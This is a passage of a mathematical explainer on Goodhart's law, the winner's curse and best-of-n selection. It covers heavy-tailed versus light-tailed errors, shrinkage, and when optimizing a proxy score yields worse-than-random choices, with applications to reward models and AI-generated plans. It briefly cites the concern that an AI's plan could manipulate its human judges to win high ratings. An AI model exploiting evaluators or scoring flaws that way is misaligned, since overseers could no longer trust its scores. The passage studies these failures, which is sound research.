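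They traced the remaining gap to papers that overstated the size of their replication samples and papers that looked for confirmation in people of different ancestry. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected prediction was that 458 of 707 findings would replicate, and 457 did. Selection bias was therefore enough to explain why so many apparently strong effects in these papers had not replicated. Many of the selected variants were still real, as the model with normal errors predicts.

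### Why the top scorer is seldom the best

As the number of candidates grows, the top scorer gets better on average but becomes less likely to be the best candidate. With two candidates and normal distributions, the higher scorer is the better one with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. This is 75% when true value and error are equally variable, which makes ρ about 0.71. With a hundred candidates and the same ρ, the top scorer is the best a little under 25% of the time. This chance falls towards zero as more candidates are added, unless the correlation is perfect.

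*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) gives everyday examples of this. The tennis players with the fastest serves are very good, but they are not the best players of their time. Hidden drawbacks might explain some cases, since extreme height could make a basketball player less agile. But Lewis argues that the pattern is too common for drawbacks to explain all of it. A scatter plot of two correlated quantities usually forms an ellipse, whose ends are rounded, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest.

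Lewis illustrates the reason with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. Someone four standard deviations above average in intelligence is probably about average in conscientiousness, for a combined total of about four. People more than three standard deviations above average in intelligence are about 43 times as common, and roughly one in 44 of them is also more than two above average in conscientiousness. That person's combined total is at least five, so they will usually be richer than the most intelligent person.

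In the example with a hundred candidates, the candidate with the highest true value has a true value of 2.51 on average and an error that averages zero, so its score also averages 2.51, around the 96th percentile. It usually ranks near the top, but its average score is about a point below the winner's.

The correlation also determines how much of an extreme score to expect in the true value. If ρ is 0.5, a candidate four standard deviations above average in score is on average two above in true value. (Lewis gives this as the result for an R-square of 0.5, but R-square is the square of the correlation. An R-square of 0.5 would give 2.8.)

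The option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. As Lewis notes, some other option is probably better, but we don't know which.

### Regressional Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this effect *regressional Goodhart*, or "tails come apart". It models the proxy as the goal plus normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise, so the goal's value will predictably be lower than the proxy's. The paper calls this the most fundamental Goodhart effect because no inexact measure can avoid it.

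They distinguish it from three other mechanisms. In *extremal Goodhart*, the relationship between proxy and goal is different at extreme values, as when the wind is too strong for an instrument to measure correctly. *Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy or its causes. For instance, a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking can raise their scores without teaching them much about the subject. *Adversarial Goodhart* involves other agents with their own goals, who exploit the proxy or respond to the incentives it creates.

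Best of n with a fixed scorer only selects among existing candidates, so the effects to expect from the selection itself are regressional and extremal. In the example where ρ is 0.71 across all candidates, the regressional effect lowers the correlation between score and true value to about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, because their scores are close together but their true values still vary a lot. However, each extra point of score still predicts an extra half point of true value, both at the top of the range and in the middle.

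### Shrinking the estimate

We can correct the winner's score by using what we know about candidates in general. The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian. It treats the true values as draws from a prior distribution and moves each score towards the prior's average. If true values and errors are both normal, the corrected estimate is

w × score + (1 − w) × average true value, where w = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²).

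In the example with a hundred candidates, w is one half, so the winner's average true value is half its score of 3.55, or about 1.77. Picking the largest score requires no further correction, because the formula already gives the average true value of a candidate with that score, and the other candidates' lower scores add no information about the winner's true value.

Shrinkage alone is not enough when the selection hides relevant data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two situations at a technology company. If the company tests many different product changes and launches the successful ones, shrinkage is enough. But if it tests one change several times and keeps only the tests that passed, it must also correct for the discarded results.

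Shrinkage requires knowing the average and spread of the true values and the size of the errors. Analysts often have to estimate the spread from the same scores they want to correct. Berman and colleagues note that this estimate is unreliable with few options, and that shrinking towards a common average can undervalue an option that is far better than the rest.

If w is the same for every candidate, shrinkage improves the forecast but doesn't change the choice or the regret, since halving every score, for example, keeps the candidates in the same order.

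Shrinking scores toward the average can change which option wins only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose that true values average zero with a variance of 1. Option A scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and option B scores 2 with an error variance of 1/3. Shrinkage multiplies A's score by one quarter and B's by three quarters, which gives 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B, so B becomes the better choice. Improving selection this way requires information about which scores are least reliable.

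In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler shows both effects in data from Amazon. The company runs A/B tests, in which it shows a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. For features that met the launch criteria in 2023 tests, shrinkage reduced the estimated total benefit to 41% of the unadjusted figure. It also changed the ranking of the teams that built them, moving one team ahead of three others that had looked slightly better before the correction.

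These results depend on the prior. Mudd and colleagues tested different priors on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Compared with taking the first result at face value, shrinkage with a normal prior reduced the average error in predicting the second result by 12%. A hybrid method, which shrinks very large results proportionally less, reduced it by 21%. The normal prior shrank the biggest successes too much because real effects were extreme more often than a normal distribution predicts. In simulations with very heavy-tailed effects, the normal prior did worse than no correction.

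The hybrid method treats the most extreme results as mostly real. This is reasonable for A/B tests, because each result is an average over many users and averaging makes its error close to normal. A reward model's score for a single piece of text isn't averaged this way, so an extreme score might need to be discounted much more.

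## When does an extreme score stop being evidence of quality?

When true value and error are both normal, a higher score is always better news about a candidate. In everyday judgement, however, people often take a very high score as a sign of error. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2024) gives the example of an A/B test with a margin of error of one percentage point. A measured benefit of 2% is very persuasive, but a benefit of 50% means someone probably set the test up wrongly. Cunningham argues that the noise in such cases has a heavier tail than the signal, so very large results come from mistakes more often than from very large effects.

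Whether this happens to the winner of a search depends on the tails of both the true value and error distributions. The results below assume the two are independent, so a candidate's quality doesn't help predict the size of its error.

### A single big jump

If a random group of people has a very high average height, probably all of them are tall, but if it has a very high average number of Twitter followers, probably one member is famous and the rest have ordinary numbers. Cunningham uses these examples to illustrate two principles from the textbook by Nair, Wierman and Zwart. When the sum of independent light-tailed quantities is very large, usually all of them contribute to it, whereas when the quantities are heavy-tailed, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of the sum. The heavy-tailed case is called the *single-big-jump principle*.

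If two independent standard normal quantities add up to 8, an even split of 4 and 4 has about nine million times the probability density of a split of 8 and 0. In 95% of such cases, each quantity lies between 2.6 and 5.4.

If two quantities from the Pareto distribution with tail index 2 and minimum 1 add up to 100, a split of 99 and 1 has about 16,000 times the density of a split of 50 and 50. The smaller quantity makes up less than a tenth of the total in 98% of cases.

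The usual formal version of the principle concerns *subexponential* distributions. If E₁ and E₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, it is subexponential when

P(E₁ + E₂ > x) / P(E₁ > x) → 2 as x grows.

For large x, the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds x by itself is almost exactly twice the chance for one draw. A limit of 2 therefore leaves almost no probability for sums that exceed x by combining two medium-sized terms. For exponential draws with mean 1, the ratio is 1 + x, which grows without limit because most large sums are combinations. Power laws, the log-normal and tails of the form e^(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1 are all subexponential. Every subexponential distribution is heavy-tailed, and the heavy-tailed distributions in common use are all subexponential. (Confusingly, some statisticians use the same word for tails that fall at least exponentially fast.)

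Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, studies the border between the two behaviours through the share that each of two independent, identically distributed, non-negative quantities contributes when they add up to exactly d. For exponential quantities, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the logarithm of the density eventually curves downwards, as for the normal distribution, the two typically contribute equally when d is large. If it eventually curves upwards, as for a power law, one typically contributes nearly all of d. Both results need a mild extra condition, which the standard examples meet. Lehtomaa found that the tail class alone does not determine which result occurs. A density proportional to e^(−x−√x) is light-tailed but still produces single big jumps, while the heavier density proportional to e^(−x+√x) produces equal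 splits.

The principle holds only for large enough sums. When many terms with finite variance are added, a moderately large total can still come from many small contributions, and a single large term dominates only at larger totals. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2023) gives sharp conditions for this transition. The terms must also be at least roughly independent. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) notes that strong dependence can break the principle. For example, two quantities that are always equal contribute equally to every sum.

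### Two theorems about extreme scores

A proxy score is the sum of true value and error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that if both have the same heavy-tailed distribution, an extreme score is almost entirely true value or almost entirely error, with equal probability. On average, half of an extreme score is true value, as it would be if both terms had the same normal distribution, but in the normal case the share is about half for nearly every extreme score.

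Equal tails are a special case, and a modest difference in scale can be enough to make either error or true value the dominant source of extreme scores. Suppose the chance of an error above t is e^(−√t), and true values have the same shape at half the scale. Errors above 100 are then about 60 times as common as true values above 100, and at 1,000 the ratio is about 500,000. For power laws with the same index, a difference in scale changes the odds only by a fixed factor. If the index is 2 and errors are on twice the scale of true values, one extreme score in five comes from a high true value, however high the threshold.

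Kwa and colleagues prove two general results about the mean true value of candidates that score above a threshold t, as t rises. (Their other theorems concern optimizers penalized for KL divergence.) These limits also hold for best of n when scores are continuous, because the winner's mean true value is a weighted average of the means above different thresholds, and the weight shifts to higher thresholds as n grows.

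Write V for true value and E for error. Their Theorem 5 assumes that V and E are independent and that

- V has a finite average,
- E is subexponential, and
- t^p · P(V > t) / P(E > t) goes to zero as t grows, for some p greater than 1.

The average true value of the candidates that score at least t then approaches the average for all candidates. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, the limiting case in which strong selection yields no more true value than no selection.

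A candidate with true value v scores above t only if its error exceeds t − v. Suppose error follows a power law with index 2 and t is 100. A candidate worth 2 needs an error above 98, and a candidate worth nothing needs one above 100, so the better candidate is only 4% more likely to pass. If t is 1,000, its advantage falls to 0.4%. As the threshold rises, ordinary differences in quality stop affecting which candidates pass, so those that pass are no better on average than those that fail.

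The proof also has to deal with candidates of unusual quality. Kwa and colleagues divide the possible true values into four regions, using a boundary h(t) that grows slowly with t:

- Candidates worth less than −h(t) are rare and need an even larger error to pass, so they hardly affect the average.
- Candidates worth between −h(t) and h(t) all have almost the same chance of passing, so their mix of true values stays the same.
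- Candidates worth between h(t) and t − h(t) would need a fairly large true value and a fairly large error together, which the single-big-jump principle makes very unlikely.
- Candidates worth more than t − h(t) nearly pass on merit alone. They are so valuable that even a few could raise the average, and the third condition makes them rare enough that they don't.

If true value and error both follow power laws, a slightly lighter tail for true value doesn't meet that condition, because its tail index must exceed that of error by more than 1. Suppose the indices are 2.5 for true value and 2 for error. Among candidates scoring above a high threshold t, the share that deserve their scores shrinks like 1/√t, but each of those is worth about t or more, so their contribution to the average grows like √t. Almost every extreme score is then a mistake, but selecting candidates with extreme scores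 still raises the average true value.

Theorem 6 describes the favourable case. It assumes that V and E are independent, that V has a finite average and no upper limit, and that

P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) → 0 as t grows.

The average true value of candidates that score above t then grows without limit as t rises, whatever the tail of V looks like. Normal errors meet the condition. About one in 110 standard normal errors above 4 is also above 5, but only about one in 15,000 of those above 9 is also above 10.

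The proof compares candidates worth less than some number c with candidates worth more than c + 1. To pass, the first group needs errors above t − c, while the second needs errors above only t − c − 1. Under the condition on E, errors above t − c become vastly rarer than errors above t − c − 1 as t rises. Candidates in the second group may be rare, but their rarity doesn't change with t, so their growing advantage eventually outweighs it. Almost all the candidates that pass are then worth at least c. The few exceptions can't lower the average much, because better candidates pass more easily within the first group too. Since c can be any number, the average grows without limit as t rises.

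Neither theorem covers exponential errors. If their mean is 1, a candidate worth 2 is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to pass a high threshold as a candidate worth 0, and this ratio stays the same as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold therefore increases the average true value of the selected candidates only up to a limit, which is 1 if true values are standard normal.

Kwa and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated candidates, using best-of-n selection with n up to 65,536. Wherever the error had a finite standard deviation, they made the standard deviation of true value twice as large, so most of the variation in scores reflected quality. With normal errors, the winner's true value rose steadily with n. They also tried log-normal errors and errors from Student's t-distribution with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, whose tails are power laws with index 3 or 5, and paired each with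 two distributions of true value. In all six combinations, the winner's true value first rose and then fell. The decline began between a hundred and a thousand candidates in five of them, and only near the end of the range in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, a power law with index ½, selection never noticeably raised the winner's true value.

### True value with a ceiling

Many true values have a maximum. For example, a patch can do no better than fix the bug. Theorem 6 does not cover this case because it requires true value to have no upper limit. Gui and colleagues work out what happens when true value is bounded and error is independent of it.

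Their result depends on how quickly large errors become rarer. If p(t) is the density of error at t, the rate is −d/dt log p(t), in nats per unit of error. Call its limit λ. As the number of candidates grows, there are three possible outcomes:

- If λ is infinite, as for normal errors, the winner's average true value approaches the best possible value.
- If λ is positive and finite, the winner's average true value levels off on a plateau somewhere between the average candidate and the best. The main example is the Laplace distribution, which is an exponential distribution extended symmetrically in both directions.
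- If λ is zero, as for power laws and the log-normal, the winner's average true value returns to that of the base distribution.

This is because a score always has more than one possible explanation. Suppose half of all patches work and have true value 1, and the other half are broken and have true value 0. A patch that scores 10 could be a working patch with an error of 9 or a broken patch with an error of 10. The first explanation needs one unit less error, and λ measures how much more likely this makes the first explanation when scores are very high. This table gives the chance that a patch with a given score works under three error distributions: normal with standard deviation 1, Laplace with scale 1, and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom.

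| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With Student's t errors, a score of 3 is good evidence that a patch works, but a score of 100 is hardly any evidence.

The winner's quality can start to fall after only a few candidates. In the same two-valued setting, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best number of candidates is 5 when errors have 1 degree of freedom, 11 when they have 3, and 22 to 24 when they have 5. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes these numbers. The tail index mainly determines the best number of candidates, and the size of the errors determines how much selection gains at that number.

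But the decline can also be too slow to show up in a limited search. For Student's t errors with ν degrees of freedom, the winner's advantage over an average candidate eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν), where n is the number of candidates. At 512 candidates, this factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found a clear decline for every ν they tried from 2.5 to 6, at all six levels of correlation between score and true value. The results were borderline with ν = 10. With ν = 30 the winner was still improving at 512 candidates, even though such errors are formally heavy-tailed and the theorem guarantees an eventual return to average.

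Gui and colleagues also identify exactly which error distributions are safe at every n. If the logarithm of the error's density never curves upwards, as with normal and Laplace errors, a higher score never lowers the expected true value, whatever the distribution of true values. For any other error distribution, there is some two-valued distribution of true value for which a higher score lowers the expected true value over some range. In Lehtomaa's analysis, the same curvature far out in the tail determines whether a large sum comes from both terms or from a single large one.

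### When true value has the heavier tail

Theorem 5 also applies with the roles of true value and error reversed. If true value is subexponential and error has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average error among the highest scorers approaches the average error of all candidates, so their extreme scores reflect high true value.

When errors are normal, a result called Tweedie's formula makes it possible to estimate how much of a score is luck from the distribution of scores alone. If f(s) is the density of scores and σ the standard deviation of error, the expected error at score s is

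−σ² · d/ds log f(s).

Suppose true values follow the Pareto distribution with index 2 and errors are standard normal. For a large score s, the expected error is about 3/s, or 0.3 at a score of 10 and 0.03 at 100. Cunningham notes that expected error falls as the score rises wherever log f(s) curves upwards. There, each extra point of score raises the expected true value by more than one point.

In A/B tests, an extreme score is probably evidence of a real effect, as long as nobody has made a mistake. Cunningham writes that the effects of product changes generally have fat tails, while the measurement noise is close to normal. A fairly large result is therefore mostly real, as the results of Mudd and colleagues suggested. But implementation errors have a heavier tail than the effects. As the measured result grows, the most likely explanation can change from noise to a real effect, and then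 to a broken test.

It is often unclear whether quality or error has the heavier tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers using an AI system to generate research plans and keeping those that human judges rate highest. Nobody knows whether the true quality of such plans has a heavy tail, and only if it does can judging errors be somewhat heavy-tailed without doing much harm. The post concludes that it is safest to make the errors light-tailed.

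### One glitch in ten thousand

The theorems describe what happens as n goes to infinity, but real searches stop much earlier, so the limit can be misleading. For example, suppose true values are standard normal and the scorer is perfect except for one bug. The bug affects one candidate in 10,000, regardless of quality, and increases its score by a random amount drawn uniformly between 100 and 10,000.

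Any candidate with the glitch beats all candidates without it. If a search includes several candidates with the glitch, the one with the largest glitch wins, almost regardless of its quality. The winner's average true value is therefore close to zero if the search includes a glitch. Otherwise, it is the average maximum of n normal draws.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one glitch | Winner's average true value | Same search without the bug |
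|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 | 4.4 |

The average peaks at about 900 candidates. The bug makes almost no difference with 100 candidates, so the bounded-search objection holds for this scorer at that scale, but selection achieves nothing with 100,000. The change is easy to miss in small tests. Someone who runs fifty trial searches with 100 candidates each has a 61% chance of never encountering the bug.

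Formally, this error is light-tailed because it can never exceed 10,000, so Theorem 6 applies and the winner's average true value must eventually grow without limit. This growth happens only when there are so many glitches that several come within a point or so of the maximum, and quality decides between them. The average doesn't return to 2.5 until there are about ten billion candidates. For searches of between about a hundred thousand and ten million candidates, knowing that the error is light-tailed is a poor guide to the result.

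The formal class can mislead in the other direction too. Gui and colleagues prove that if normal errors are mixed with power-law errors, however rare, the limit changes from the best possible value to the average one. But if only one candidate in a billion has a power-law error, a search over a thousand candidates has at most a one-in-a-million chance of including one.

The frequency of large errors among the n candidates searched is therefore a better guide to the outcome than the tail class. An error is large here if it lifts an ordinary candidate above the best score that quality alone would produce. If such errors occur with frequency q, they start to dominate the results when n approaches 1/q.

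The size of these errors matters much less. If the bug added between 10 and 20 points, the averages would be nearly the same up to 10,000 candidates, because 10 points is enough to win. Larger errors are easier to notice, however. Scores without the bug rarely exceed 4, so a score of 5,000 would stand out and the designers could discard it. A candidate that gained only 5 points from the bug would also win most searches that included it, but its score could be mistaken for that of an exceptionally good candidate.

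### The worst case is an average candidate

When true value and error are independent, the average true value of the winner never falls below that of a random draw. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves this for candidates that score at or above a threshold t. Among candidates with a given error x, the ones that pass have a true value of at least t − x, and removing the lowest values from a group can't lower its average. This holds for every x, so it also holds overall. The argument works for every threshold and every tail, and the same weighted average as before extends it to best of n.

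So on average, selection here does no worse than waste effort. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that "catastrophic" refers to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network trained on a new task completely forgets an old one. The network does not become much worse than random at the old task, and likewise the winner in catastrophic Goodhart is no worse than a random candidate. If a typical candidate is harmless, a winner chosen for its error alone is typically harmless too.

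This protection depends entirely on independence. In a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy calls that assumption implausible for most applications, because a proxy usually behaves differently in different domains. Smiles ordinarily indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more inanimate copies of human faces than actual humans. An expert's opinion of a research plan ordinarily reflects the plan's quality, but superhumanly clever manipulation in the plan could break that relationship completely. In these cases, the size of the error depends on the kind of candidate the search finds.

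## When does selection pick something worse than a random draw?

If true value and error are independent, the winner of a search is on average at least as good as a random candidate. If they are dependent, the winner can be far worse than a random candidate on average, even when the scorer's errors average zero for every kind of candidate.

Suppose 99 in 100 of a model's plans are worth 0, and the scorer's errors on them are normal with standard deviation 1. The remaining one in 100 does serious damage and is worth −10. The scorer gives half of these damaging plans a score of 20 and the other half −40, which averages to the correct −10. A plan drawn at random is worth −0.1 on average. If a search picks the highest-scoring of 100 plans, there is a 39% chance that it picks a damaging plan scored 20, so its pick is worth −3.9 on average. With five plans the average is −0.25, and with a thousand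 it is −9.9.

The errors cancel on average, but a damaging plan that scores −40 is not selected. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes an exercise to construct an unbiased scorer that does worse than random, and *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* solves it with a similar coin flip, in which the size of the error grows as true value falls. The average true value of the top scorers then falls without limit. The same construction works for any distribution of true value that has a finite average and no lower limit.

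### Error tails that are thickest for bad options

In those examples, checking how much the scores of bad plans vary would reveal the problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that unlimited harm is possible even if the error averages zero and has the same standard deviation at every level of true value. Only the tail of the error differs between good and bad options.

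In their construction, true values are at most 0 and average −1, and an option worth −h has probability density e^(−h). Its large positive errors follow a power law with tail index 3 + 1/(1 + h). The index is 4 for the best options and 3.5 for options worth −1, and it approaches 3 as options get worse.

An option worth −h therefore scores above a high threshold t with a probability of roughly t^(−3 − 1/(1 + h)). Worse options are more likely to pass, but they are rarer. The product of this probability and e^(−h) is largest at h = √(log t) − 1, so the typical option that passes gets worse without limit as t rises.

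The average value of the selected options falls very slowly as the score threshold rises, though. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, options that score above a million are worth about −3.5 on average, and fewer than one option in 10^18 scores that high. No realistic search would come close to unlimited harm in this example, so the theorem alone doesn't answer the bounded-search objection. Other relationships between quality and error cause harm with much less search.

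### Two explicit couplings

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that true value and error are independent and consider two specific ways they could be linked. Selection on the proxy remains benign under one link, but under the other its effect reverses and it lowers true value.

In the benign case, true value and error are jointly normal with covariance c. If their variances are σ_V² and σ_E², the average true value of candidates that score above a high threshold t is about

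t · (σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_E² + 2c).

When true value varies more than error, this fraction is positive for every possible covariance c, so true value rises without limit. A positive covariance makes the fraction smaller, because error accounts for more of a high score, and a negative covariance makes it larger. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect benign because true value keeps rising, even though the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers falls to zero, as it does with independent normal errors.

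The condition on the variances is necessary. If true value has variance 1, error has variance 4 and c is −1.5, expected true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. This negative correlation also holds among ordinary candidates, so even a small test would reveal it. Under joint normality, selection can't look helpful in small searches and then become harmful in large ones.

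Selection can pick something worse than a random draw in the second coupling. True value follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error is at least 1, follows a power law with tail index α, and tends to be larger when true value is lower. An option with true value v has an error above x with probability e^(−v(x^α − 1)). Among options that score above a high threshold t, the average true value is then about t^(−α), which approaches 0 as t rises. With α = 2, about one option in 400 scores above 20, and these options have an average true value of about 1/400, compared with 1 for a random draw. A search over several hundred options therefore ends with one whose true value is close to 0.

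Majka and El-Mhamdi note that true value falls faster here when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of the usual pattern. This happens because selection is measured by the threshold. Fewer options pass a given threshold when the tail is lighter, and the share that pass is also about t^(−α). For large n, the top 1/n of options by score therefore have an average true value of about 1/n, whatever the tail index.

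### Scale beats shift

Selection can also do worse than a random draw when every error is normal. In a joint normal distribution, only the error's average, not its spread, can depend on true value. Gui and colleagues study errors that average zero at every true value r but have a standard deviation σ(r) that depends on r. They assume that true value is bounded and that σ(r) is largest at a single point in its range. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's average true value approaches that point. If σ(r) is largest at the lowest true value, best of n therefore approaches the worst possible result.

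They summarize this as "scale beats shift". The log-likelihood of a score s, for a candidate with true value r, is

−(s − r)² / (2σ(r)²) − log σ(r),

up to a constant. When s is large, the biggest term is −s²/(2σ(r)²), in which true value matters only through the spread. The direct advantage of a higher true value is s·r/σ(r)², which grows in proportion to s rather than s². If every candidate has the same spread, the s² terms are equal and the direct advantage decides the outcome, which is why independent normal errors are safe. Any difference in spread eventually outweighs it.

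In the earlier example, patches were worth 1 if they worked and 0 if they didn't, and a score of 10 almost guaranteed a working patch under standard normal errors. If the standard deviation of the errors rises to 1.5 for broken patches only, a score of 10 is nearly 60 million times as likely for a broken patch as for a working one.

Another natural case is a scorer that is typically wrong by the same percentage for every candidate. The spread of its errors is then proportional to the size of the true value, whether positive or negative. When the worst possible loss is larger than the best possible gain, the true value of the candidate picked by best of n approaches the worst loss as n grows.

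Gui and colleagues also simulated searches with up to 512 candidates. True values had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and errors were about seven times as spread out for the worst candidates as for the best. They tried six levels of correlation between score and true value, from 0.5 to 0.95. At four of the six levels, the winner's true value peaked and then clearly declined as the number of candidates grew. The largest decline, 1.9 standard deviations, left the winner worse than a random draw. At one of these four levels, the scorer's rank accuracy was still 83%. When they instead gave the best candidates the noisiest scores, the winner's true value was still rising at 512 candidates at all six levels.

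Making a scorer more accurate can make selection worse. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* starts with standard normal true values and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, for which selection raises true value without limit. It then removes the error from every candidate whose true value is more than one standard deviation from the average. Excellent candidates now score exactly their true value, so they lose to candidates closer to average with large positive errors. As the search grows, the winner's average true value approaches 1. The comment gives the limit as 0, but it is 1 because, among the candidates that still have errors, those with higher true values need less error to reach a high score. Good candidates did well in the original example partly because they were overestimated as often as the others.

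### Right and wrong answers compete in the tail

For the many tasks whose answers are either right or wrong, Gui and colleagues give a condition that needs no assumption about the errors. Let Λ(s) be the probability density of score s among right answers, divided by its density among wrong answers. The odds that an answer with score s is right are the odds for a random answer multiplied by Λ(s). An answer with score s is therefore less likely to be right than a random answer when Λ(s) is below 1, which means that the score is more common among wrong answers than among right ones.

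Yano and colleagues treat best of n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Two properties determine how accuracy changes with n. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy if a random right answer outscores a random wrong answer more than half the time. In very large searches, accuracy approaches 100% or zero depending on which group has the heavier upper tail. This gives four phases. For normal scores, the average scores determine the initial direction and the standard deviations determine the limit:

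| | Right answers have the wider spread | Wrong answers have the wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers have the higher average | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong answers have the higher average | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards zero |

If the spreads are equal, the probability that the top score comes from the group with the higher average approaches 1 as the number of draws grows. It can approach a value strictly between 0 and 1 only if the two tails are almost perfectly balanced, which for normal scores means the distributions are identical.

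The dangerous phase is the one in the upper right, because small tests look good. To estimate when it turns, Yano and colleagues use √(2 log n) for the height of the best of n normal draws. Let right answers have average score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. The two maxima are level when

μ_c + σ_c √(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 log n),

which gives the crossover

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

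If the averages differ by 1, n* is about 3,000 when the standard deviations differ by 0.25 and about 7 when they differ by 0.5. The formula is very sensitive because it squares the ratio of the two differences inside an exponential. Measuring the difference in standard deviations as 0.20 when it is really 0.25 would give an n* of about 270,000 instead of 3,000.

The formula is also only a rough guide, as Yano and colleagues acknowledge, because √(2 log n) is too high at realistic sample sizes. If we use the exact value that a normal draw exceeds with probability 1/n, the crossing at 3,000 draws from each group moves to about 32,000, and the one at 7 moves to 44.

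A worked example shows what happens to accuracy. Suppose half of all answers are right, right answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have an average of 0. The chance that best of n returns a right answer is then:

| Candidates | Wrong answers' standard deviation 1.25 | Wrong answers' standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 70% | 65% |
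| 100 | 73% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 58% | 6% |

With a standard deviation of 1.5, accuracy peaks at about five candidates and selection becomes worse than random after about 60. With a standard deviation of 1.25, accuracy peaks at about 30 candidates and selection remains better than random until nearly 50,000. In both cases, the crossover n* lies between the peak and the point where selection becomes worse than random. A limited search therefore protects well against a small difference in spread but poorly against a moderate one.

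Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule for cases where nobody knows which answers are right. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher average as the right answers, and stops sampling once the number of candidates reaches the estimated n*. If the wrong answers have the higher average, the rule mislabels the two groups and fails.

### Why bad candidates may have noisier scores

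All these reversals require that scores for bad candidates vary more, or at least are more prone to large overestimates. One reason to expect this is that a learned scorer is constrained mainly by its training examples. Its scores for very different candidates depend on how it extrapolates, so they may be far too high or too low. Selection also tends to move towards such candidates. Manheim and Garrabrant describe selection as pushing a metric away from the region where it was most accurate.

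Unfamiliar candidates may also be worse on average. There are usually far more ways to break a program than to fix it, so a patch unlike any normal patch is more likely to be broken than exceptionally good. Wrong answers are also more varied than right ones. A mathematics problem may have one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones, each from a different mistake, and some of the wrong ones will score highly.

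A large search can often select an unfamiliar kind of candidate even when that kind is rare. Suppose ordinary candidates have standard normal scores, but one candidate in 1,000 is unfamiliar, with scores that average −1 and have a standard deviation of 4. An unfamiliar candidate has the top score in about 2% of searches over 100 candidates, 13% over 1,000, and two thirds over 10,000, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail. If the unfamiliar candidates are harmful, their rarity makes a search over 100 candidates fairly safe, but not one over 10,000.

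These arguments make the pattern plausible but don't establish it for any particular scorer. Unusual candidates can also be unusually good, and then noisy scores help to find them. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* predicts that complicated plans will vary more in true value, because they have larger effects on the world, and will be harder to evaluate. An extreme score would then usually belong to a complicated plan, and the result would depend on whether complicated plans with high scores tend to be good. The post also notes that some very good plans may be easier to evaluate, since a computer can check a formal proof efficiently. But the scorer must also avoid overestimating bad plans, as the example with the errors removed shows.

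The candidates can also change what the proxy measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually acquire a taste for whatever it shows them. The proxy predicts user satisfaction but underestimates how strongly tastes shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, had an actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best version reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as suggestive rather than compelling evidence. In such a system, the proxy's error depends on how the algorithm changes its users, so there is little reason to expect the error to be independent of quality.

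### Is dependence the likelier cause of failure?

Replies to the original posts on catastrophic Goodhart argued that dependent errors are more likely to cause failure than independent errors with heavy tails. Kosoy's objection that proxies behave differently in different domains is one version of this argument. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* recommends making errors light-tailed, having a reason why training on feedback differs from simply selecting high scores, or having an account of why dependence helps. Another commenter on that post considered independence such a bad assumption that this advice amounted to little more than having a favourable account of dependence and of how training works.

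The post lists independence among the assumptions that real life violates. In the replies, one of its authors explains that they started with independent errors because they wanted to study regressional Goodhart, the effect of luck alone. Earlier work had already formalized how optimizing for one goal can damage another. They found it more interesting that selection can fail even when quality and error are unrelated, which Kwa and colleagues later proved in full. To get results worse than random, they would have had to assume a particular form of dependence, and they couldn't think of a simple one. The author adds that extremal Goodhart, where the proxy itself breaks down at extreme values, is probably more important overall.

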